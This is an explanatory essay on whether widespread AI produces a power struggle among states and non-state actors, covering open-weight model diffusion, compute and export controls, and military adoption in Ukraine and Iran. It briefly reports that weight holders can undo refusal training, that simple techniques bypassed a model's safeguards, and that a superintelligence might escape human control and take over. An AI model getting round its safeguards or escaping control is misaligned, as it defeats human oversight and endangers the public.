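# Does widespread AI lead to a struggle for power among states and non-state actors?

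## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

Some analysts of international security expect a constant struggle for power among governments, companies, armed groups and private individuals if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) becomes available to many of them. They reason that advanced AI lets whoever has it do things that once required an army, a laboratory or an intelligence service, that actors with such abilities have reason to fear one another, and that no court or police force has the authority to settle disputes among them all. The claim covers both relations between countries and order within them. Other analysts reject it. Some think nuclear weapons will keep deterring war between the major powers regardless of AI. Others expect that only a few actors will have the money and computing hardware for the strongest systems, or that a single state or company will get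 so far ahead that nobody can compete with it.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, sets out eight scenarios for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. One scenario, the Wild Frontier, gives a detailed picture of the world that the claim describes. Export controls on advanced chips fail, and developers lose control of their AI models because someone publishes or steals them, or because building them is cheap. Companies race to automate, governments look for military advantage, criminals and political radicals pursue their own aims, and the more reckless among them run systems that nobody has properly tested. The United States and its adversaries both become weaker.

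Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for the size of the consequences and say that they are not predictions. The Wild Frontier scenario therefore illustrates what the claim would look like if it were true, but is not evidence that it is. They compare the scenario with the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made a world of many nuclear states seem possible. Far fewer states built the bomb than people then feared, so the comparison also gives some reason to doubt the claim.

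### Terms

Scholars of international relations use the word *anarchy* for the absence of any authority above the actors that can enforce rules on them. This does not imply chaos, since Japan and Australia have no common government over them and neither prepares for war with the other. The definition owes much to Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neorealism, which explains the behaviour of states by the structure of the international system. His *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) describes anarchy as the lack of a central monopoly of legitimate force.

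By this definition, states already live in anarchy, so AI cannot create it among them. It can only change who competes and by what means. In a later article, *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz held that new weapons and a change in the number of great powers leave his theory as useful as before. Inside a functioning country, however, companies, gangs and citizens do have a government over them. Anarchy among them would be new, and it would appear only where state capacity broke down, meaning the government's ability to tax, police, administer and enforce its decisions.

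*Polarity* is the number of leading powers in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system two and a multipolar system three or more. The usual examples are the United States after the Soviet collapse of 1991 for unipolarity, the Cold War for bipolarity, and Europe before 1914 for multipolarity. Scholars disagree about which label fits the present. Even a unipolar world is anarchic, because the strongest state may be unable to govern the rest. Because polarity counts only the leading powers, a world in which thousands of small groups could make a dangerous virus might still be bipolar.

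A *non-state actor* is any individual or organised group that is not a government. Technology companies, insurgents, drug cartels and lone hackers are all examples.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology, and of the ability to use it, from its first developers to others. Its opposite here is *concentration*, in which one actor or a few keep the technology to themselves. "Everyone has AI" can mean that everyone rents it, that everyone owns a copy, or that everyone can build it. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. If its developer offers it only as an online service, millions of people can use it, but the developer can watch what they do and cut them off. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify, and no one can recall the copies. In scenarios by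 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, open weights prevent a concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. Training a new frontier model is harder than running a copy of one, because it takes large amounts of *compute*, the hardware and time used to train or run AI, and nobody can copy a data centre like a file. The Wild Frontier requires at least that everyone owns a copy, and mostly assumes that everyone can build AI.

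### The argument in five steps

The claim sounds like a single prediction. Taken apart, it contains five.

1. Advanced AI spreads to many actors.
2. Having it gives those actors power, meaning the ability to get their way when others resist.
3. Actors with no authority above them compete for power.
4. Competition among many such actors is unstable or violent.
5. The same happens inside countries, as the state loses its hold on companies, armed groups and individuals.

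Each step can fail even if the others hold. The spread of AI (step 1) stalls if AI stays expensive to build. Pavel and colleagues describe this in a scenario called Cold War 2, where the ingredients of AGI are fairly easy to get, but data centres, chips and electricity cost so much that only large firms and states can afford them, and the United States and China lead. Governments might also stop the spread on purpose. In another scenario, an AI accident damages critical infrastructure and frightens states into a treaty, which the two leading powers then quietly evade.

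AI may also spread without giving its holders much power (step 2). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. Power is also partly relative. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but if everybody had such a lawyer, the advantage would vanish and the courts would work better than they do now. This is a good argument about lawsuits, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it applies poorly to a person who wants to release a pathogen, because that person needs no advantage over anyone.

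On competition (step 3), Waltz argued that a contest for power can begin without anyone seeking power for its own sake. States that want only to be safe will still arm against one another, because the steps one takes for its own safety make others less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Waltz built the theory for states, although he remarked that tribes and street gangs fight wars too. It applies to a company or a militia only if no government can restrain them, which is what step 5 claims. For non-state actors, step 5 therefore has to happen before step 3.

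Competition might also stay within bounds (step 4 fails). *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats it as close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, since China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already learn from one another and battle-tested systems are reaching new buyers. The evidence that any of this makes war between great powers more likely is weak, and the paper leaves the question open. In Ukraine, massed armoured attacks now suffer ruinous losses because of cheap drones and dense sensor coverage, which may favour the defender and so discourage attack.

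AI's effect on order inside countries (step 5) depends on whether governments or groups such as criminal gangs gain from it faster. The tools that help a criminal group find flaws in software also help a security agency sift far more data than its staff could read.

Because steps 1 to 4 form a chain, moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Step 5 depends only partly on the chain. It needs AI to spread and to confer power, but a government could lose control of its own territory while relations between the great powers stayed calm. The outcome could still be bad if one of the steps fails. If AI doesn't spread, for instance, a few actors hold all of it.

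### Competition, instability and violence

People who foresee "many powers" may mean several strong states, a shift of power from states to non-state actors, or actual fighting. Any of these can happen without the others. AI might make five or six states roughly equal in power while each kept firm control at home, which would be multipolarity with no gain for non-state actors. Or the world might stay bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of every other country, but become much more dangerous because small groups everywhere learned to make biological weapons.

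Evidence that AI leads to competition or instability would not be enough to show that it leads to violence. Competition means that actors try to gain or keep power at one another's expense. Most of the ways they do this don't involve fighting, such as arming, spying, courting allies, and outbidding each other for chips and engineers. Instability means that a small shock, such as an accident or a misread military exercise, could lead to a war, the fall of a government, or another large change. Violence means that people use force. The two superpowers competed intensely for four decades during the Cold War without fighting each other directly, though they backed opposite sides in wars that killed very large numbers of people elsewhere. Europe in the spring of 1914 was at peace but highly unstable. A country can also have a very high murder rate under a government that nobody is able to overthrow.

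Waltz argued that anarchy produces cold wars, meaning lasting hostility and preparation for war, and that hot wars grow out of cold ones. His theory explains why war recurs over the centuries, but he was explicit that it does not explain why any particular war breaks out. Step 4 therefore cannot be refuted by a calm year or confirmed by a single war. Better evidence would be a change in how often crises occur and how they end.

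"Stability" is also ambiguous. Jim Mitre, Michael Horowitz and their fellow editors note in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that the word generally concerns conflict between states. AGI could severely disrupt economies and institutions without leading any two states to fight. An author who predicts instability in that wider sense may therefore not disagree with one who predicts stability in the narrow sense.

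### Who holds the claim and who disputes it

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, presented a popular version of the claim in his TED talk *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025). He asked how society should distribute the power of AI and drew two axes. Along the "Let It Rip" axis, developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and AI strengthens individuals, businesses and developing countries. He expects this to lead to chaos, as deepfakes overwhelm the information people rely on, fraud soars, hackers threaten critical infrastructure, and malicious people do dangerous things with biology. Along the "Lock It Down" axis, regulators confine AI to a few trusted companies or to the state. He expects this to lead to dystopia, as wealth and power become more concentrated than ever and governments use AI to watch everyone. Harris wants a narrow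 path between the two, on which everyone who holds some of AI's power bears a matching responsibility.

Nearly everything on his list of "chaos" is harm within societies. The list leaves out war between states, so his "chaos" differs from the anarchy of international relations theory, and the talk bears on step 5 far more than on step 4. The talk gives examples but doesn't estimate how likely either ending is. Both endings could also happen at once, since a government can use AI for mass surveillance while criminals use it to rob citizens. *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode on the same theme, goes further and suggests that chaos would make a turn to dystopia more likely, presumably because frightened people accept harsher controls.

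The episode's guest was Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He had argued in the foundation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that AI puts liberal democracy at risk of either becoming an all-seeing state or fragmenting. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon expects AGI to help individuals and small groups obtain weapons capable of mass killing, but he expects nuclear deterrence between states to survive AGI.

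Fearon also argues that AI will change institutions slowly. Even if AGI produced a superb design for a swarm of drones, somebody would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to reorganise itself around the new weapon through thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. This argument is compatible with the view that resources still decide who holds power. That view implies a contest between two dominant powers, with nearly everyone else as a customer, as Cold War 2 shows.

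Another view is that one actor wins. Rendall and colleagues consider what would follow if a state gained a decisive lead through superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. They write that such a state could turn anarchy into hierarchy, with itself at the top. The struggle among many would then be temporary. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top position instead, and they oppose racing to build one.

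Zuckerberg disputes the claim on different grounds. He accepts that AI will spread and wants it to. In his view, people and institutions with competing interests check one another, and wide access to superintelligence makes everyone safer. Meta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it builds personal AI for billions of users. The argument also assumes that the state will still have the most AI once access is widespread. Zuckerberg writes that police, armed forces and other defenders will have more compute than those who mean harm, and so will get more intelligence out of the same models.

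## How widely is advanced AI spreading?

Copies of capable AI models spread within months. In early December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was about as good as the best one on sale three months earlier, though the estimated delay for particular skills was up to seven months. The ability to build such models spreads much more slowly because building them requires computing hardware, most of which is in the United States. Step 1 of the argument, that advanced AI reaches many actors, is therefore largely true if it means having a fairly recent model, but much less true if it means building a new one.

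### How AI spreads

The simplest way for AI to spread is for a developer to publish a model's *weights*, or trained parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that people who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. But users can also run the model privately and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it.

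Many of the leading open-weight models come from China. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted over 100,000 derivatives (adapted versions) of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The count shows how much developers build on Qwen, but not how many people use the results. Brookings, an American think tank, says that Chinese models appeal to users because they offer about 90% of the capability of an American model at a fraction of the cost, and that they are gaining users in the United States too.

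Chinese companies give away AI models that are expensive to build. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, name as motives the pursuit of prestige and influence abroad and the wish to undercut American firms whose business depends on selling access to their models. Tech Policy Press adds that Chinese firms have too few advanced chips to serve many users while also training their next models. If they publish the weights, others can run the models on their own chips.

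This openness may not last. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The next day President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. In the same speech he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

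Anyone may download a model of that size, but few people can run it at home. Even at four bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent the machines. For individuals, smaller models matter more. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in real use was probably somewhat longer.

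AI also spreads through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This requires only an ordinary customer's access and lets the developer benefit from expensive research without repeating it. Kotasthane and colleagues credit distillation, along with more efficient model designs, with making training much cheaper in China. Distillation helps followers stay close to the leader but does little to help them overtake it, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

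Published methods spread advanced AI further, because they help other developers build new models. Chinese laboratories have developed model design and training techniques that are now standard across the industry, according to the USCC. Once a technique's inventors have described it, copying it costs almost nothing, but using it still takes engineers and chips.

Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model would have frontier AI immediately. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had leaked them publicly online. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so theft could give one more government frontier AI without spreading it to anyone else. Estimates of how far AI has spread would miss this because they rely on public releases.

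Paid access to a provider's model is the easiest way to get advanced AI and gives users the least control. Customers need no hardware and get a better model than any they could download, but the provider can cut them off, and a government can order the provider to do so.

### What slows it down

Chips are the main constraint on building frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. A country outside the two leaders can therefore greatly increase its compute in a year and still fall further behind in absolute terms.

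The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep its lead. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that China's progress with open-weight models has exposed the limits of this strategy. The controls don't seem to have kept the quality of Chinese models far behind the frontier. They have probably done more to limit how many users Chinese firms can serve, since those firms struggle to find enough chips, and they may have encouraged the firms to publish their models' weights.

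Developers sometimes restrict access to their models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so the researchers have an interest in drawing attention to Zhipu's weak safeguards. Still, the timing suggests that restricting access to a model gives defenders months to repair their systems.

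Governments can also cut off access, as the United States did in June 2026. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Less than two weeks later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

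To make sure it complied with the US order, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI, another American developer, to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide, but Mythos 5, the stronger model, returned only for US-based organisations that the federal government had approved (Newsday).

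The order shows how much control a government has over paid access. No government has that control over open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models for cyber risk don't cover open-weight models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A second Brookings analysis argues that the cut strengthened other countries' desire for AI that Washington cannot take away. If that is right, cutting off access pushes customers towards the models the United States controls least.

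### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by finding out how long ago a closed model, one that users can reach only through its developer, was as good as the best open-weight model. Besides Epoch AI's general estimates and AISI's work on cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give separate estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

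| Published | Source | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months (8 points) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

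Epoch AI's points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. For the May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the delays between the two dates. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

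The four-month lag depends on how Epoch AI defines "significantly". Benchmark scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a lenient test. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

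AISI ran its own cyber tests on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also built a simulated company network and measured how far models got through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real one. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

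The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. However, V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Raschka, who writes about AI research, used a different index and compared models on a single day, December 3, 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, and a closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

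Much of the disagreement between the estimates therefore comes from method. Raschka's is a snapshot taken a month after a strong release, while Epoch AI's general figures are averages that include the long waits between releases. The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence of a real change, because the October 2025 figure is an average over almost three years and the May 2026 figure is an average over only five months.

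The cyber estimates differ partly because AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Barry tested its successor, GLM-5.3. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI cautioned that its estimate could not show how soon open-weight models would match those two. Barry's estimate of the lag may be longer because of those jumps, or only because the tests differed.

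### Why the true gap is larger

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes public or has public test results. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The measured lag is four months, but the company had its model for eight months before everyone else could download an equivalent. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, for safety, competitive or business reasons, and that this may make its estimate too low. Outsiders also can't distill a model that is kept internal, which may lengthen the delay further.

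Epoch AI gives another reason to think its figure is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. Developers of open-weight models may be working harder to raise scores on public tests, which would make those scores overstate how useful the models are for real work.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are. Taking the May figures at face value, a gap of 8 points over four months means progress of 2 points a month. If progress doubled to 4 points a month, open-weight models could stay four months behind and the gap would still grow to 16 points. The lag would have to shrink to two months for the gap to stay at 8 points.

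Frontier AI progress may have sped up in 2026. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, or a little over 1 point a month. By November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a rise of a little over 2 points a month since April. If the scale stayed the same over that period, progress roughly doubled in speed, and each month of delay now leaves a follower about twice as far behind.

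### Will many actors be able to build frontier AI?

Foreign policy experts are split on how widely the ability to develop frontier AI will spread. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed over 350 people with knowledge of AI, security, law and related fields. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate how concentrated the ability to produce frontier AI would be in 2035. About 46% expected two or three actors to be able to develop frontier models, while the other 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and non-state actors.

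The average answer would be misleading, because few people gave it. Only 10% put the slider between 40 and 60, and most of the rest clustered towards one end or the other. The researchers suggest that respondents may disagree about whether models will keep improving as they get larger and are trained with more compute, or about what it means for frontier AI to spread. If they disagree about the meaning, the split is less interesting, because someone thinking of downloads and someone thinking of data centres could give opposite answers while expecting the same future. Respondents also expressed little confidence in their forecasts.

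Over 60% of respondents thought that the nationalisation of a leading laboratory, or a serious AI accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier models, and 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would do the same. More than 65% thought that a major open-weight release, or an alliance of developing countries to pool compute, would spread that ability. The answer about open-weight releases is debatable, because such a release lets thousands of groups run and adapt a model but doesn't provide the chips they would need to train its successor.

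Winter-Levy considers what governments should do in each of four scenarios rather than forecasting a single outcome. The study is about *middle powers*, influential states that are not superpowers and do not lead in frontier AI. Their prospects depend on how fast AI progresses and on the *frontier premium*, Winter-Levy's term for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The four scenarios combine fast or slow progress with a high or low premium.

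Fast progress and a large premium lead to Chokepoint World. Huge amounts of compute bring large gains, laboratories find ways to block distillation and guard their methods, and American systems pull away from Chinese ones. The United States then has the means and motive to decide who may use the best AI, and Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of such a system in the events of June 2026. A country's best protection may be to control an essential part of the AI supply chain. In Tiered Access, the best systems are also worth rationing, but progress is slower, so countries with worse access have more time to adjust.

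If the premium is small, a government that loses access to the best model can switch to one that is nearly as good. A country's position then depends on how well it uses AI that almost everyone can get. In the Adopt for Advantage scenario, progress is slow, which benefits the countries that put AI to work soonest. In Transform or Die, progress is so fast that countries which fail to reorganise their economies around AI fall badly behind. These scenarios come closest to the widespread AI that step 1 requires.

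Transform or Die, which combines fast progress with a small premium, is harder to reach than it looks. If followers stay the same number of months behind, faster progress makes the premium larger, so they must catch up more quickly as the leaders speed up. Distillation and AI that helps with research might allow this, but unequal access to chips and models that companies never release make it harder.

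A small premium would also not guarantee that many actors could build frontier models. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) considers both whether models become interchangeable and how much money it takes to compete. In one of its scenarios, Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but they are so expensive to produce that only enormous companies can do it. Buyers could choose among several suppliers of nearly identical models, but almost none of those buyers could produce such models themselves.

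## Does having AI give an actor power?

Having an advanced AI model gives an actor some power, but how much depends mostly on what else the actor has. A state with money, hardware, factories and armed forces willing to reorganise can gain a great deal. An actor with only the model gains much less, except at tasks where one success is enough, such as breaking into a single badly defended network. Step 2 of the argument, that AI gives its holders power, is therefore true for some actors and tasks. It would be true for many more if AI could replace the skilled people that weaker actors lack.

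### Why adoption matters more than invention

Armies with the same technology have often gained very different amounts of power from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with *adoption-capacity theory* in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. The cost is lower if civilian industry already makes the parts. The organisational change is greater if an armed force has to rethink its main job, or if its most powerful officers lose status. Expensive innovations that need little reorganisation favour rich, established powers, while cheap ones that need a lot of it favour younger, more flexible organisations and can change which states are strongest.

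Aircraft carriers were demanding in both respects. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for launching planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield. Even after everyone knew this worked, copying it was hard. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work.

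Cheaper technologies followed a similar pattern. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move its forces quickly. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany's large advantage came from a new way of using them together. These are cases that suit the theory. It is also hard to judge an organisation's capacity to adopt something before it has tried, a difficulty Horowitz admits for explanations based on military culture.

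Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it improves many other technologies and is not itself a weapon. He considered only narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, and described two possible futures. If armies could use much the same AI as businesses, it would spread quickly, early leads would not last, and armies with equally good systems would compete on numbers. If the most valuable uses were purely military, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, rivals would struggle to copy them, and competition would stay among leading powers such as the United States, China and Russia.

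So far, the first future looks more accurate, because the leading models are commercial products and open-weight models follow them within months. However, Horowitz also expected trained systems to need far less computing power to run than to create. This is still true of a single copy, but an actor that wants to run thousands of copies of a large model for days needs a data centre.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology most benefits the country that spreads it through the most industries, even if another country leads in inventing it. To spread it, a country needs many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Ding calls the schools, training and professional bodies that produce them *skill infrastructure*.

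Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain machinery. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and became the largest industrial power. In the late 20th century, Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips that many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

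If Ding is right, a country can become more powerful by using models it did not build. He thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, also distinguished adopting AI from inventing it, but they thought China might do better at building existing AI into its work and weapons. Ding's cases all took decades and involved major industrial countries, so we can learn little from them about how AI would affect a war next year or a group of twenty people.

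### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Knowing how a weapon works, or even stealing its designs, may not be enough to build it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to make its jet fighters as good as American ones.

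Much of the difficulty comes from small faults. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli note that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. They make a similar point about software in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. A modern fighter runs on millions of lines of code. Even if programmers made only 5.9 errors per 1,000 lines, 5 million lines would contain 29,500 errors, some of which could ruin a mission.

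The Gillis had earlier applied this reasoning to drones, concluding in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated. A single high-end drone, such as the American Reaper, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, according to their summary in The Diplomat, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016). In the 2003 Iraq War, the Global Hawk surveillance drone flew 3% of surveillance missions and helped the United States find and destroy 40% of Iraq's tanks. It could do so only because satellites carried its images, command centres processed them, and jets attacked the targets. The Gillis predicted that drone strikes would not proliferate and that drones would probably not redistribute military power.

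The Gillis' prediction about drone strikes was wrong. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study published by the Australian Army's research centre, that 118 countries now have armed drones, compared with three in 2010, although the two counts may use different definitions. The Gillis were thinking of aircraft like the Reaper, but Iran, Russia and Ukraine didn't have to copy it because they built far simpler drones in enormous numbers. An actor that can't build the best weapon may find a cheap one that can do enough of the same tasks. The Gillis' other point, that drones need a large organisation behind them, has proved much more accurate.

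### What Ukraine needed besides drones

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025, according to Molloy, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. A pilot steers these small drones by watching video from their cameras. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, estimates that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Zagorodnyuk is a former Ukrainian defence minister, and Molloy relied partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, so both may present the programme favourably. Still, production on this scale leaves little doubt that drones have given Ukraine military power.

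Ukraine had to reorganise its forces to get this result. It created specialist jobs for drone operators and established the Unmanned Systems Forces, which Molloy describes as the world's first separate military branch for uncrewed systems. Brigades repair and modify their own drones, and successful changes can reach the battlefield within weeks or even days. A shortage of soldiers helped push Ukraine to adapt, and Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold its front line. Horowitz had expected countries with small populations and plenty of capital to find replacing soldiers with machines attractive.

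However, no single form of organisation seems necessary. Ukraine relies on hundreds of firms and volunteer groups, while in Russia the state directs most development and production. Zagorodnyuk judges that each side is ahead in some areas.

Drones also need data and communications. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into a shared picture of the battlefield, so a cheap drone with a short flight time can go straight to a target that another source has found. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service, on long-range drones. Russia still had the drones, but it had relied on a network it did not control to steer many of them in real time.

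The contest over jamming shows why factories matter. When the enemy blocks a drone's radio signal, software can guide the final approach. Operators can also steer the drone through a long, thin glass fibre, which nobody can jam. A Ukrainian radio expert identified Russian drones of this kind in March 2024, and Ukraine had copied them a week later, according to Molloy. Getting enough fibre took much longer, and a better AI model would not have produced it. A manufacturer told Molloy that 500 metres had cost $1,000 when the company built its first such drone in 2022, and that both sides bought their spools from China.

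Numbers matter a great deal when both sides have similar weapons. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains this partly with Lanchester's laws, a set of equations about combat from the early 20th century. The best known applies when every unit can fire at any enemy unit. It makes a force's strength equal to the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number:

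strength = quality × number²

A side with twice as many drones of the same quality is therefore four times as strong, so the smaller side would need drones four times as good to match it. Real drone battles don't meet the equation's conditions exactly, but the equation shows why slightly better software may not make up for having fewer factories.

AI has so far played a supporting part in the war in Ukraine. Zagorodnyuk wrote in April 2026 that much of the intelligence in drone warfare was still human and that fully autonomous weapons often performed worse than expected. In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets despite jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned, however, that AI could be leading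 battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). For now, the war is better evidence of how armies turn a cheap, widely available technology into power than of how much power advanced AI provides.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The United States has used AI to make an already powerful military faster. Its Maven programme began as a way to analyse drone video automatically. In 2018, Horowitz considered it easy to adopt because it didn't threaten any high-status jobs or change how the armed forces worked as a whole.

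Maven has since grown into a system for finding and selecting targets, with software from the American company Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). This is strong evidence that AI can add to a state's power. But the United States already had the aircraft, missiles and intelligence to act on a long list of targets. A country with the same software but no long-range weapons would have had a list of targets it couldn't strike.

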